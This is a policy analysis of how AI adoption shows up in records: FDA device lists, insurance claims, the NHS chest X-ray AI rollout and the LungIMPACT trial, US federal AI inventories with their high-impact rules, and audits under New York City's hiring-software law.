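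A bail judge can tell a courtroom that a defendant scored low, but Pennsylvania judges have only the words "Additional Information", which don't help them justify a sentence to a victim or a newspaper. By hiding the score to protect defendants, the Commission may also have removed the main reason a judge would have had to mention it. The comparison can only suggest this, because the hearings also differ in other ways. For example, a sentencing judge usually has more time and knows more about the case.

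## Hospital AI: cleared, bought and used

Medical AI, like Pennsylvania's sentencing tool, can appear in records even if no one consults it. People often quote one kind of record as if it were another. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lists the AI devices that companies may sell, health services can count the hospitals that have installed them, and insurance claims show some of the patients on whom doctors used them.

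### The FDA's list

The FDA's list of AI-based medical devices grew from 1,247 entries in July 2025, according to FDA Law Blog's *FDA’s Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies*, to 1,614 after its update of 4 September 2026, according to the software vendor IntuitionLabs. About 76% of the devices authorised by the end of 2025 were for radiology. None of the 1,614 uses generative AI, according to *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (Mesko, 2026), so the count excludes the chatbots that doctors ask about patients' symptoms.

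The list leaves out a good deal of health care AI. The FDA regulates only some of this AI as medical devices, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). The agency finds entries by searching its public summaries for AI-related terms, and it adds a device later if the summary was not out in time. One count on 5 December 2025 found 1,357 devices, and a later count for the whole year found 1,451. At the 2024 pace of 253 a year, the rest of December would have added fewer than 20, so most of the 94 additional devices had probably been on the market for some time before they were listed.

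Even a complete list would give little information about how much the devices are used, though some estimates of AI risk use the number of cleared devices to measure this. Each entry gives the device, its maker, the date and the review panel, but no buyers. It also gives little evidence of whether the device helps patients. About 96% of the devices listed in July 2025 came through a route called 510(k), in which the maker shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Clearance is only the start of due diligence, the researcher Ordóñez told AuntMinnie in *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes*.

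*1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Lunde, 2026) reports a December 2025 count that Ordóñez worked on. Of the 1,357 devices, 34 were linked to a registered prospective trial, and three had been studied for outcomes such as deaths or readmissions. The search covered the American trial register and PubMed, so it could have missed trials registered in other countries, but a few missed trials would not change the overall result much.

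### What insurance claims show

American doctors bill insurers using codes from the American Medical Association. Some codes are specific to AI, so researchers can search claims for them and count how often doctors bill for the software. *Characterizing the Clinical Adoption of Medical AI Devices through U.S. Insurance Claims* (Wu et al., NEJM AI, 2024) did this and found that use was concentrated in a few AI services and varied by region. At about that time, *The Evolving Regulatory Paradigm of AI in MedTech* counted only 16 codes for 16 AI procedures, although the FDA had already cleared hundreds of devices.

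Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Software Among Commercially Insured Populations*, repeated the analysis with a database of private insurance claims. Among about 16 million adults, they found 14,133 uses of AI software between 2018 and 2023, in the care of 8,272 people, or about one in 1,900. Annual use rose from 335 to 6,939.

One service, which estimates from a heart scan how much a narrowed artery restricts blood flow, accounted for three-quarters of all uses. Four of the study's codes belong to this service, so some scans may be counted more than once. Men made up 62% of patients, and 89% of patients with a recorded address lived in metropolitan areas. The paper came out in July 2026, but its data stop at the end of 2023, so it cannot show whether use kept growing at that pace.

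Claims also miss most of the software a hospital might run. If a hospital pays a yearly licence fee for a program that marks suspicious areas on chest X-rays, the radiologist still bills the usual fee for reading each X-ray, and the claim looks the same as it would without the program. Zhang and colleagues warn that their method may miss AI built into scanners, installed on a hospital's own systems or delivered through electronic health records.

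It is also hard to tell from payment records whether hospitals used AI during a patient's stay, because Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, pays them a set amount for an episode of illness, whatever software they used. It has made exceptions for a few new technologies. *Paying for artificial intelligence in medicine* gives the example of Viz LVO, a stroke program for which a hospital could receive up to $1,040 on top of the standard payment.

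A code does not guarantee payment either, and a clinic has little reason to fill in one that brings no money. Many AI codes are temporary, which lets a doctor record the use of a new technology before insurers have agreed to cover it, as *Human-centered AI in healthcare teams* explains. In late 2024, only two machine-learning tools had permanent codes, the heart-scan service and a tool that detects eye disease in people with diabetes, according to *Reimbursement in the age of generalist radiology artificial intelligence*.

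The claims figures are therefore a minimum. A triage program that reads every head scan in a hundred hospitals could have no claims at all. The concentration of claims is partly real, but it also reflects which companies managed to get a billing code.

### The NHS programme

Installation is better documented in England's National Health Service (NHS), because one programme paid for it and researchers followed it from the start. In July 2023, NHS England launched the AI Diagnostic Fund. It gave £21 million to 66 of the country's 124 acute trusts, the organisations that run hospitals, for software that reads chest X-rays and CT scans. The trusts bought the software through 12 regional networks.

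*Procurement and early deployment of artificial intelligence tools for chest diagnostics* (Ramsay, Crellin and colleagues, 2025) reports how far the programme fell behind. The team, led from University College London, interviewed 51 people, observed 57 meetings and other activities, and read 166 documents.

| | Plan | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts | Agreed by November 2023 | Signed in March, May and September 2024 in the three networks studied most closely |
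| First use on patients | December 2023 | May 2024 at the earliest sites |
| Trusts using the tools | 66 | 24 by November 2024, 43 by June 2025 |

Eighteen months after the planned start, 23 of the 66 trusts were still not using the tools, for reasons that had little to do with how well the software read X-rays. Sixteen suppliers bid in the networks studied and only two won. Some of the losers alleged bias or brought legal challenges. The networks chose the software but could not sign contracts on behalf of their trusts. IT staff often had to repeat the installation at each trust because the trusts' systems differed. Many trusts would not or could not process safety and privacy forms that didn't follow their own templates.

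Dedicated project managers helped, but some trusts gave the work to clinical staff on top of their usual duties. The interviews may understate the difficulties, because one of the two networks that did not take part in the study was having extensive implementation problems.

Most of the remaining trusts caught up. By July 2026, 64 trusts were using AI every day and it supported one in three chest X-rays in England, according to Civil Service World's *Healing 'pilotitis'* (2026), which draws on an interview with an NHS England official. In terms of installation, this was an assimilation gap that closed about two and a half years late. In November 2024, when nearly two-thirds of the funded trusts had no working tool, the gap could have been mistaken for decoupling.

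However, "supported" probably means only that the software analysed the X-ray, which it does automatically. The reader may not have looked at the result. In the trusts that Ramsay and colleagues studied, readers had to finish their own assessment before opening the software's, and the reader's assessment took precedence. This order would make it unusually easy to measure how much readers rely on the software if the system saved each report before and after the reader saw the software's findings. Few trusts seem ready to do anything like this.

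The same team published its second evaluation in March 2026, and three of the researchers discuss it in the Nuffield Trust's *Evaluation of AI in chest diagnostics* (2026). Where the team could measure it, the software moved about 90% of the images with a high suspicion of cancer towards the front of the queue. Staff liked having a second opinion. But some trusts then followed up more patients and others fewer, and the researchers could not tell why. One trust had to stop using its tool when the supplier went bankrupt.

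Costs were lower than just before the software arrived. The gain in quality-adjusted life years was negligible. Many trusts lacked the data to monitor the effect, and this had apparently not counted against them when they applied for funding.

These results come from trusts that were better placed than most. Under the study's protocol, *Implementation, Experiences, Impact, and Costs of Artificial Intelligence in Chest Diagnostics* (Ramsay, Sherlaw-Johnson and colleagues, 2025), only trusts already running the software were eligible, and the three to be studied in depth were chosen partly for the quality of their data.

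In June 2026 the government promised £20 million to bring the software to every trust by 2029. More than 4 million patients had already received a faster lung cancer diagnosis or all-clear, according to the Department of Health and Social Care's *AI to speed up cancer diagnosis for millions of NHS patients* (2026). The department said radiologists now analysed scans in four days on average, compared with eight days "for the most complex cases previously". If the eight days apply only to complex cases and the four days to all cases, the comparison exaggerates the improvement.

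### Faster reports, same diagnosis

The best test of whether the software speeds up care is LungIMPACT, a randomised trial run in five English trusts between July 2023 and December 2024. *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026) analysed 93,326 X-rays requested by family doctors. A program called qXR examined every X-ray, and on randomly chosen days it also alerted the radiology department to suspected abnormalities so that staff could report those X-rays first. On the other days, staff reported X-rays in the usual order. Readers could see the software's marks on both kinds of day, so the trial tested the effect of prioritising X-rays, not the software as a whole.

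| Median time from X-ray to | Without the alert | With the alert |
|---|---|---|
| Report | 47 hours | 34 hours |
| CT scan | 53 days | 53 days |
| Lung cancer diagnosis | 46 days | 44 days |
| Start of cancer treatment | 72.5 days | 76 days |

Only the difference in reporting time was statistically significant. The CT figure is longer than the time to diagnosis because it includes many scans unrelated to the X-ray. Among CT scans done within 14 days, the median was 8 days in both groups. Cancer stage at diagnosis did not differ either.

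This is means–ends decoupling, because staff used the alerts and reports came sooner, but patients did not get a diagnosis any faster. "The bottleneck isn't the reporting; it's everything that happens next," Woznitza said in the hospital trust's announcement (UCLH, 2026). National guidance calls for a CT scan within 72 hours of a suspicious X-ray. Of the 2,766 CT scans done within 14 days, and so probably prompted by the X-ray, only 477 met that standard.

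Thirteen hours is also a small saving on a wait of about 45 days. Even if all of it had carried through to the diagnosis, patients would have been diagnosed about half a day sooner, and the researchers had designed the trial to detect a difference of ten days. They hoped that an early report would lead to a series of earlier appointments. The trial is good evidence that this did not happen, but it could not have detected a half-day gain.

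The trial and the government's claim conflict less than they seem to. A faster report gives people with clear X-rays an earlier all-clear, but for people with cancer the report is only the first step. In LungIMPACT, 0.6% of X-rays led to a lung cancer diagnosis. If that rate held for the government's 4 million patients, about 24,000 of them had lung cancer, and nearly all the benefit the department describes went to people who did not. Relief from worry is worth having, but the department also promises quicker treatment in its press release.

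### When readers and the software disagreed

In LungIMPACT, the software and the radiology report disagreed on 30% of X-rays. Expert readers reviewed 26,505 of these disagreements. They found nothing that needed action in 81% and recommended some follow-up in the other 4,994. The paper's abstract puts the follow-up figure at 6,750, but that matches the paper's own table only if it includes 1,756 disagreements that nobody reviewed.

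Most of the software's disagreements with the reports were therefore safe to ignore, but not all. In 53 of the 558 people with lung cancer, the software marked the X-ray as abnormal but the report did not. Those 53 people waited a median of 106 days for a diagnosis, compared with 38 days when both identified an abnormality. In another 22 people, the reader noticed an abnormality that the software missed.

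The 53 people might not have done better if the radiologist had acted on the software's mark. The researchers know of only a few cases in which the reader had clearly made a mistake. The software may have flagged something unrelated to the cancer, and cancers that are hard to see probably take longer to diagnose anyway. The trial also does not show whether those readers had looked at the mark.

Experiments that compare readers with and without software come closer to measuring reliance on it. Woznitza and colleagues cite one that used 2,568 old X-rays and scored accuracy as the chance that a reader would rate an abnormal X-ray as more suspicious than a normal one, so that guessing scores 0.5 and perfect judgement scores 1. Radiologists scored 0.71 alone and 0.81 with the software, while the software alone scored 0.96. The radiologists changed their judgements often enough to improve, but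 they closed only two-fifths of the gap between their score and the software's. In a second study, of 6,006 X-rays from a respiratory department, the software raised readers' scores only from 0.861 to 0.886.

Such experiments probably make reliance look more worthwhile than it is on an ordinary working day. Researchers sometimes choose sets of X-rays with an unusually high share of abnormal ones, so an alarm is more likely to be right. In LungIMPACT, the X-rays came straight from family doctors and false alarms were common. Readers said they quickly dismissed most of the false alarms. A radiologist who has learned to do that saves time but may also dismiss a correct alarm.

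### Where waiting times fell

Patients have moved through care faster in a few places. At one English trust, the wait between a chest X-ray and a CT scan fell from 6 days to 3.6 after the trust introduced AI. But it redesigned much of the pathway at the same time, which Storey and colleagues, who studied the change, saw as a serious obstacle to crediting the software. In a small Scottish evaluation, the average time to treatment fell from 58 days to 51. That service had also added a radiologist, administrative support and someone to guide patients through their appointments, and its costs rose by £3.59 per X-ray.

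The largest improvement came without AI. Several of the LungIMPACT researchers had earlier tested a service in which radiographers reported the X-ray immediately and could send the patient for a CT scan the same day. The median time to a lung cancer diagnosis fell from 63 days to 32. The study included only 49 cancers, so the true effect could be much smaller, but a one-month reduction is hard to dismiss.

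Together, these studies suggest that most of the improvement came from redesigning the pathway. None of them compares the new pathway with and without AI, so the software may still help once there are enough follow-up appointments. Nuffield Trust's researchers saw better results in trusts that were not short of CT capacity, which is consistent with this. Woznitza and colleagues suggest that an alert should trigger an immediate human review and, if the reviewer agrees, a bundle of further tests.

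A breast screening trial in England may provide evidence on whether AI helps doctors find cancer earlier. The £10 million trial, launched in November 2026, will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

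## Government lists of AI uses

An executive order of December 2020 required US federal agencies to publish lists of the AI they use, and Congress made this a legal requirement in 2022. Agencies report their own uses in these lists, which are called AI inventories. Unlike the FDA's device list, which doesn't identify buyers, an inventory entry gives the agency that has the system and the stage the project has reached. This should make inventories the better guide to use, although their totals have changed by hundreds for reasons that had little to do with use.

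### What agencies must report

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal agencies, sets the rules for these lists. Its *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) applies to the latest list. Each entry is a "use case", a specific scenario in which an agency designs, develops, buys or uses AI for its work.

Agencies sort use cases into four stages. A use is in pre-deployment while the agency is developing or acquiring the system, and a pilot during a limited test. It is retired if it was on the previous year's list but the agency has since discontinued it, and the agency must list it once more before removing it. A use is deployed if the AI is being "actively authorized or utilized" to support the agency's work. Because of the "or", a tool that staff may use but never open is listed as deployed, just like one they use all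 day.

The public lists leave out some AI. The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies do not file inventories, and other agencies omit national security systems. Basic and applied research is also exempt, unless it aims to build an application for the agency, already significantly influences decisions about individuals, or has an approved agreement to go into operation. Agencies may withhold entries that the law lets them keep from the public, but not to avoid embarrassment. For 20 everyday uses, such as drafting documents, summarising reports and unlocking phones by face, an agency can report each use once, however many of its offices have it.

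OMB asks agencies what problem the AI should solve, what benefits they expect, what the system produces and who built it, but not how many people use the system, how often, or what they do with the output. The Department of Energy's *DOE AI Use Case Inventory* adds estimated licence counts for everyday tools, which measure access. OMB's deputy director for management gave another measure of access in FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, saying that more than three-quarters of major agencies had deployed a chatbot to at least 10,000 employees.

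### The 2025 list and NASA's 407 new entries

OMB published the combined 2025 list in April 2026. It contains 3,611 uses, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025*. Valerie Wirtschafter's Brookings study, *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), reports a 69% increase over 2024. Government Executive reports 105% because it uses a 2024 total of 1,757, while Brookings' percentages imply about 2,130. Earlier totals are also hard to compare. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, counted about 1,200 uses for fiscal year 2022 in *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), while Brookings counts 710 for 2023.

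Most of the listed uses are not in operation. Brookings found that nearly 60% of those with a known stage were in pre-deployment or pilot, and FedScoop reports that about 9% of the list was retired. That leaves roughly three in ten, or about 1,100 uses, in operation, compared with about 200 that GAO found for 2022. The two counts cover different agencies under different rules, so the exact ratio means little. Still, uses in operation have grown faster than the lists, which is some evidence of a real expansion. Wirtschafter told FedScoop that the latest rise probably came from both better reporting and new uses, and also from NASA.

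NASA listed 18 AI uses in 2024 and 425 in 2025, more than any other agency except the Department of Health and Human Services. Its spokeswoman, Jennifer Dooren, told FedScoop that the rise did not come from any major change in strategy or actual use. She attributed it to changed reporting requirements and feedback on the 2024 list, after which NASA included research and development uses it had not reported before. She said most of NASA's AI remains in research because the safety standards for human spaceflight are so strict.

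NASA's count had also been high in fiscal 2022, when it and the Department of Commerce had the most entries, according to GAO. If the counts measured use, NASA would have stopped using AI for a while and then resumed.

A change in NASA's reporting accounts for more than a quarter of the government's increase. Without NASA, the total would have grown by about 51% instead of 69%. NASA's entries also made science the most common category, and they would have lowered any incident rate calculated per listed use without making anything safer. The Department of Energy's count has been just as erratic. It jumped in 2023, which the department attributed to a clarification of what counted as research, then shrank in 2024 and more than quadrupled to 340 in 2025.

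Agencies also disagree about what counts as one use. Brookings found that some agencies listed statistical programming languages such as R and Stata as separate uses, occasionally more than once, while others did not list them at all.

### Uses missing from the lists

The Small Business Administration (SBA), which supports small firms with loans and help in winning government contracts, made the opposite error. GAO's *AI in Small Business Contracting* reported in May 2026 that the SBA had published no inventory for any year from 2021 to 2024. Yet in 2021 the agency had adopted a machine learning tool to detect fraud in its pandemic loan programmes. The tool assessed applications for loan forgiveness and was designed to clear those with a low risk of fraud automatically. It could therefore change decisions without anyone choosing to consult it, but no public inventory listed it in those years.

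Officials at the Small Business Administration (SBA) told the Government Accountability Office (GAO) they had believed the agency had no AI uses to report for 2021 to 2023, but they had not asked about AI outside the office of the chief information officer. In 2024 the agency introduced a form for staff across the agency to submit uses, compiled an internal list of 21, and stated on its website that it would publish an inventory by December. It did not do so, and officials could not explain why, because nobody had documented the decisions and the responsible staff had left.

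By March 2025, all 21 of the SBA's AI uses had been decommissioned or paused, or had never been deployed. The agency had stopped all AI use that month to check it against new executive orders and its new technology chief's priorities. If the SBA had published its list on time, the federal count would have included 21 uses that were not running three months later. GAO does not report how many uses fell into each category, so some may have worked well until the pause.

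The SBA's first public inventory, in March 2026, listed seven AI uses with operational dates in 2025. Officials told GAO that these were in early development and had no end users yet. GAO recommended that the SBA write down its reporting procedures. The SBA agreed, and a bill in the U.S. Congress would require it to do so.

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency, published incomplete lists of its AI uses. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), IRS criminal investigators had several AI tools from contractors for gathering online information to build cases. In June 2025, none of these tools was in the IRS's inventory, even though the internal version can include uses too sensitive to publish.

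Officials explained the omissions to GAO by saying that they had found OMB's 2024 rules unclear about commercial tools, and that they may have left some uses out because an entry could reveal information to people outside law enforcement. In a related case, the IRS had not listed the AI, including biometric technology, that a contractor, ID.me, used to verify taxpayers' identities. IRS officials had not known that the service involved AI. One official had tried keyword searches of contracts, but the agency had still not examined thousands of contracting documents that might reveal other AI.

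Late entries also distort the trend. The IRS's inventory grew from 10 uses in August 2022 to 126 in June 2025, but the number of projects at most tripled, because 42 of the 126 had begun before June 2022. One tool for spotting possible insider threats took more than two and a half years to reach the list.

The entries that did reach the inventory often contained little information. GAO found at least one flaw in 62 of them, and over a quarter of all uses had no stated benefit. After losing more than three-quarters of its staff in 2025, the team in charge of the inventory stopped its quality reviews and accepted incomplete entries.

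A single entry can also cover very different amounts of decision-making. The IRS built one model to choose tax returns for research audits, and two other units later used it to choose returns for ordinary audits. GAO wanted the three uses listed separately, but the IRS kept them in one entry because their goals were similar. The agency's 13 voice bots and chatbots for taxpayers handled nearly 25 million sessions in the 2025 filing season, up from about 5 million a year earlier, but the inventory lacks usage records of this kind. An official also told GAO that the IRS might not deploy a model for prioritising audits because the agency might no longer have the staff to do them.

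The IRS agreed with all eight of GAO's recommendations. Its February 2026 policy specifies how the rules apply to contractors' AI and to sensitive law enforcement uses.

### When AI is "a principal basis" for a decision

Agencies must also mark "high-impact" uses. For these, they must test the system before deployment, assess its effects, monitor it, train its operators and give people a way to appeal, unless the agency's chief AI officer waives a requirement. They had until 3 April 2026 to comply or stop using the system.

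An April 2025 OMB memo defines AI as high-impact if its output "serves as a principal basis" for decisions or actions that significantly affect matters such as civil rights, access to jobs or credit, or health and safety. The Biden administration had applied similar duties to AI that could "control or significantly influence" such outcomes. Both are influence tests, legal rules that cover an AI system only if its output has enough influence on the decision.

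OMB presumes that AI used for some purposes, including screening applicants for federal jobs, is high-impact. An agency can set the presumption aside if an official documents that the use does not meet the definition. FedScoop counted 110 uses on the 2025 list for which agencies had done this, about one for every four that kept the high-impact label. Wirtschafter told FedScoop that many agencies justified this by saying that the AI was not the principal basis for a decision, a definition she called "extremely narrow".

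Brookings also matched just over 1,000 uses by agency and name across the 2024 and 2025 lists. Of those that had carried one of the Biden-era risk labels, 175 became high-impact and 32 lost their special status. Nine of the 32 were Justice Department law enforcement tools, and the 32 included software that sorts threats reported to FBI field offices. For more than half of the 32, the agency cited the principal-basis test. Another eight uses gained a label they had not had before.

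Agencies apply the test inconsistently. Within the Department of Homeland Security, Immigration and Customs Enforcement removed the high-impact label wherever the output was not the principal basis for a decision. Customs and Border Protection kept the label on such uses while noting that the output was not the sole basis. Two Justice Department offices appear to have listed the same tool for predicting whether prisoners will reoffend, one as high-impact and the other as not.

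Scott Kupor, who directs the federal government's personnel office, gives the most detailed reading of the test in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (2026). The memo advises that AI output is generally not a principal basis for a decision if an official independently reviews the evidence and decides on that basis. A human signature alone is not enough, so the use is high-impact if officials approve the AI's summaries of job applications without reading the applications. The memo includes model wording that agencies can adapt to explain why a use is not high-impact.

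Kupor's standard is that officials should be able to reach the same result from the source documents alone. This is sensible, but an agency would struggle to show that it complies, because its files do not record what officials would have decided without the AI. Dane County's judges usually chose what the risk tool recommended even when they had not seen the recommendation, so frequent agreement does not prove rubber-stamping. Written reasons do not prove independence either, as judges elsewhere cited a risk score when it suited them. An agency could test whether it meets the standard by withholding the AI's summary for a random share of applications and comparing the decisions.

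The memo also urges agencies to adopt AI to hire faster. A summary saves little time for an official who still reads every application in full, so the conditions for avoiding the label weaken the reason for buying the tool. Officials under pressure to fill posts may read less than the agency assumes in its paperwork.

Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden-era rules, told FedScoop that a simpler question would be whether the AI is part of the decision-making process at all. A usage log can help show whether officials consulted a tool, whereas the current test depends on whether they relied on it. Friedler's question would put many trivial tools through the same safeguards, but it would be much harder to evade by describing a review that nobody carries out.

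High-impact uses made up 12.3% of the 2025 list, down from 16.5% for the predecessor category in 2024, although their number rose from 351 to 445. NASA accounts for part of the drop in share, because only one of its 425 entries is high-impact. Without NASA, the share would be about 14%.

Brookings found that more than 85% of the high-impact uses already deployed lacked some of the required risk information. It counted a safeguard as missing if the agency described it as "in process" while the system was already running. The figure measures disclosure, so an agency may have safeguards that it has not described. The agencies also published most of their lists before the April deadline for having the safeguards in place. Even so, someone affected by a deployed system cannot tell whether a safeguard is missing or just not described.

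Nearly half of all high-impact uses belong to the Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs hospitals and pays benefits. Friedler said the department's 2024 list had described how it managed risk and protected veterans, but the new one had less detail. She said the department might still be taking the same care, but the missing detail gave her "a lot less confidence".

### New York's lists

New York City, too, still had no complete list of its agencies' AI tools, according to a follow-up that the state comptroller, Tom DiNapoli, published in August 2026 to his 2023 audit of how city agencies govern AI (City & State, *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance*, 2026). The city relies on its agencies to report their own tools, and some of its risk assessments are voluntary. Smart Cities Dive reports that the city had only partly carried out each of the three 2023 recommendations,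 and that its agencies still lacked an agreed definition of AI.

A spokesman for the city's technology office replied that it was reviewing the findings and that its annual report in March had documented a record number of algorithmic tools. But a list that relies on self-reporting can grow every year and still miss a large share of what agencies use. Without an agreed definition, two departments may also report the same software differently.

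City law now requires an Office of Algorithmic Accountability, due by June 2026, to examine agencies' tools and handle complaints from the public. City Hall told City & State that the budget included six positions for the office, but City Hall had announced nothing further about its work. A separate city law covering private employers also has disclosure problems.

In New York State's first inventory, only 13 of roughly 100 agencies reported AI that could "directly impact the public" (Zou, 2026, *New York Is Struggling to Track Its Own AI Use*). The other agencies may have no such AI, or they may read the phrase narrowly, and the count doesn't show which.

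### What the lists have improved

Federal reporting has improved. Brookings found that 41 agencies reported uses in 2025, compared with 21 in 2023. GAO found incomplete or inaccurate data in 15 of the 20 lists it reviewed from 2022, and two lists included things that the agencies later decided were not AI. Since the 2024 edition, OMB has put the agencies' lists into one public file, so researchers no longer have to collect dozens of spreadsheets in different formats. The April 2026 deadline also led several agencies to revise their entries. Some added detail about risk, and others removed the high-impact label.

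A list gives auditors something to check. GAO found the missing IRS tools by comparing the inventory with documents and interviews, and the IRS has since begun adding ID.me's AI. A complete list can also save money. Officials in one IRS unit told GAO they might not have built a tool for analysing a particular tax form if they had known another unit already had one.

The requirement to report retired uses is especially valuable because announcements and purchase records rarely show when an organisation gives up on a system. About 325 entries on the 2025 list were retired. If agencies followed OMB's definition, all of these were on the 2024 list, so agencies dropped about 15% of that year's uses. Some had probably never gone beyond development.

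The remaining uses are harder to track. OMB requires each to have an identifier, but several agencies leave it out of their published lists, and agencies also rename projects. Brookings could match only about half of the 2024 entries to the 2025 list. For the other half, a researcher cannot easily tell whether a pilot went into operation, continued under another name or ended.

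## New York City's audit law for hiring software

Unlike federal agencies, which have to list their AI uses even when the AI carries little weight, private employers in New York City have to disclose hiring software only if it carries enough weight in their decisions. Each employer judges that for itself. Local Law 144, which the city enacted in late 2021, regulates "automated employment decision tools", programs that use machine learning or similar techniques to score, rank or sort applicants for jobs or promotions. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) began enforcing the law on 5 July 2023. No government had previously required bias audits of commercial software of this kind.

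### A yearly audit, a summary and a notice

DCWP's guide *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) explains employers' duties. An independent auditor must check a tool for bias no more than a year before the employer uses it, so continued use requires a new audit every year. The employer must post a summary of the results on its website, along with the date it began using the tool. It must also give applicants who live in the city at least 10 business days' notice before using the tool, and tell them which qualifications or characteristics the tool assesses.

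These duties apply to early screening as well as to the final choice, but not to software that searches a résumé bank for people who haven't applied. Each violation carries a fine of $500 to $1,500 per day. The law places no duties on the companies that make the software, and it doesn't require employers to act on a bad result. If an audit shows that a tool rejects far more women than men, the employer can publish the figures and keep using it, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

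The main figure in an audit is the impact ratio:

impact ratio = share of a group that is selected ÷ share selected in the most selected group

In an example from *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), 100 men and 100 women apply and the tool advances 50 men and 40 women. The ratio of women's selection rate to men's is 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8. Federal agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. This "four-fifths rule" is a rule of thumb, and Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio.

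Many tools give scores and leave the selection to the employer. For these, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants, then divides it by the highest share for any group. The auditor must do this by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. The combined results can differ sharply from the separate ones. In one example from DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), a tool scores applicants for "culture fit", and the ratio for women is 0.82. For Asian women it is 0.33, because 25% of them score above the median, compared with 75% of Hispanic men. The example includes only 12 Asian women, though, so one or two different scores would change that ratio a lot.

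The median may also have little to do with how the employer uses the scores. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above it, which gives a ratio of 1. If the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and 15 of them are men, women are a third as likely as men to get an interview. The ratio would still be 1 if recruiters never looked at the scores.

Missing data can change the result as well. In another of DCWP's examples, a tool advances 44% of Black applicants and 52% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.84. The calculation leaves out 250 people whose sex or race is unknown. If 22 of them were Black applicants whom the tool rejected, and the white rate stayed the same, the ratio would fall below 0.8, the threshold in the four-fifths rule. Gerchick and colleagues found that missing data could often hide violations of this rule in the audits employers and vendors published.

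### Same software, different legal status

The law covers software that employers use to "substantially assist or replace" their own judgement. DCWP's rules narrow this phrase to cases where the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion based on human judgement or other evidence. Coverage depends on how much the tool influences the decision, as it does under the federal "principal basis" test and a similar exemption in the European Union's AI Act.

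Suppose two employers buy the same program, which scores résumés from 0 to 100, and use it to choose whom to interview.

| Weight in choosing interviewees | Employer A | Employer B |
|---|---|---|
| Software's score | 40% | 30% |
| Years of experience | 30% | 35% |
| Written test | 30% | 35% |
| Does the law apply? | Yes | No |

An applicant to Employer A is entitled to a notice and can read an audit, but an applicant with the same résumé gets neither from Employer B unless it lets the score overrule its recruiters.

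The test is whether the score counts for more than any other single criterion, which can give odd results. A score that counts for 34% falls under the law if two other criteria count for 33% each, but a score that counts for 50% does not if a written test counts for the other half.

A score's official weight can also differ from its actual influence. If nearly all of Employer B's applicants have plenty of experience and pass the written test, the software's score determines who gets an interview, even though it officially counts for 30%.

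During the rule-making, the research institute Data & Society objected in its *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection* that the city's definition was too narrow. The hospital system NYU Langone objected to the 10-day wait. It had received 368,536 applications for 12,796 positions in a year, about 29 for each, and needed data analytics to process them, according to the comments on DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)*. Its comment does not show whether its software met the definition. With that many applications, an employer's description of how much its recruiters rely on a score matters a great deal, and outsiders cannot check it.

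### What 155 students found

For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 Cornell University students look for the required documents in October and November 2023, about four months after enforcement began. The students acted as job seekers and spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, searching its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed profiles. They did not apply, so they could not have seen notices sent only to applicants.

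The 391 employers were a random sample from a list made up mainly of firms that had recently hired Cornell graduates. Eighteen had posted an audit report, 13 had posted a notice, and 11 had posted both. Among the 267 employers with a job open in New York City at the time, 14 had posted an audit report and 12 had posted a notice.

Some of the documents were hard to find. Employers put them in page footers, in FAQs, or among privacy notices and diversity statements. Students often gave up after clicking through an average of 17 to 19 pages. The researchers then wrote to the employers and found two audit reports that the students had missed.

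The 5% rate doesn't show that most employers broke the law, because nobody outside the companies knows how many of the 391 used tools that the law covers. If 20 did, the 18 published audits would mean that 90% complied, but if 200 did, the figure would be 9%.

### Seven reasons for a missing report

Wright and colleagues call this problem null compliance, meaning that outsiders cannot tell whether a missing disclosure breaks the law or means that no covered tool is in use. They list seven possible reasons for a missing disclosure, which differ in their legal status.

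| Possible reason | Has the employer broken the law? |
|---|---|
| It does not use such a tool | No |
| It uses one but does not know about the law | Yes, if the law covers the tool |
| It has decided that the law does not cover its tool | Only if it is mistaken |
| It is still looking or waiting for an auditor | Yes, if it uses the tool in the meantime |
| It has an audit but keeps it private to limit legal risk | Yes, if it uses the tool |
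| It sends its notices by email or post | Not for the notice, but the audit summary must still be online |
| It has posted the documents where few people will find them | Possibly, because the rules require a "clear and conspicuous" place |

All seven look the same from outside. The researchers also surveyed employers, and 23 of the 26 that completed the survey replied that the law did not apply to them. That answer fits both the first row and the third, and the researchers could not check it through the survey. One of the other three employers said it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for New York City jobs.

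A published audit also does not prove that an employer uses a covered tool. Employers may publish one as a precaution, and one employer in the study posted an audit with a long disclaimer in which it argued that its software fell outside the law. Several others posted statements that they did not rely solely on automated tools, but the law can still cover a tool that is one of several factors if it counts more than any other.

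### The state's audit of enforcement

DCWP has legal powers that students lack, but it made little use of them. On 2 December 2025, the state comptroller published an audit of the law's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the audit found enforcement "ineffective".

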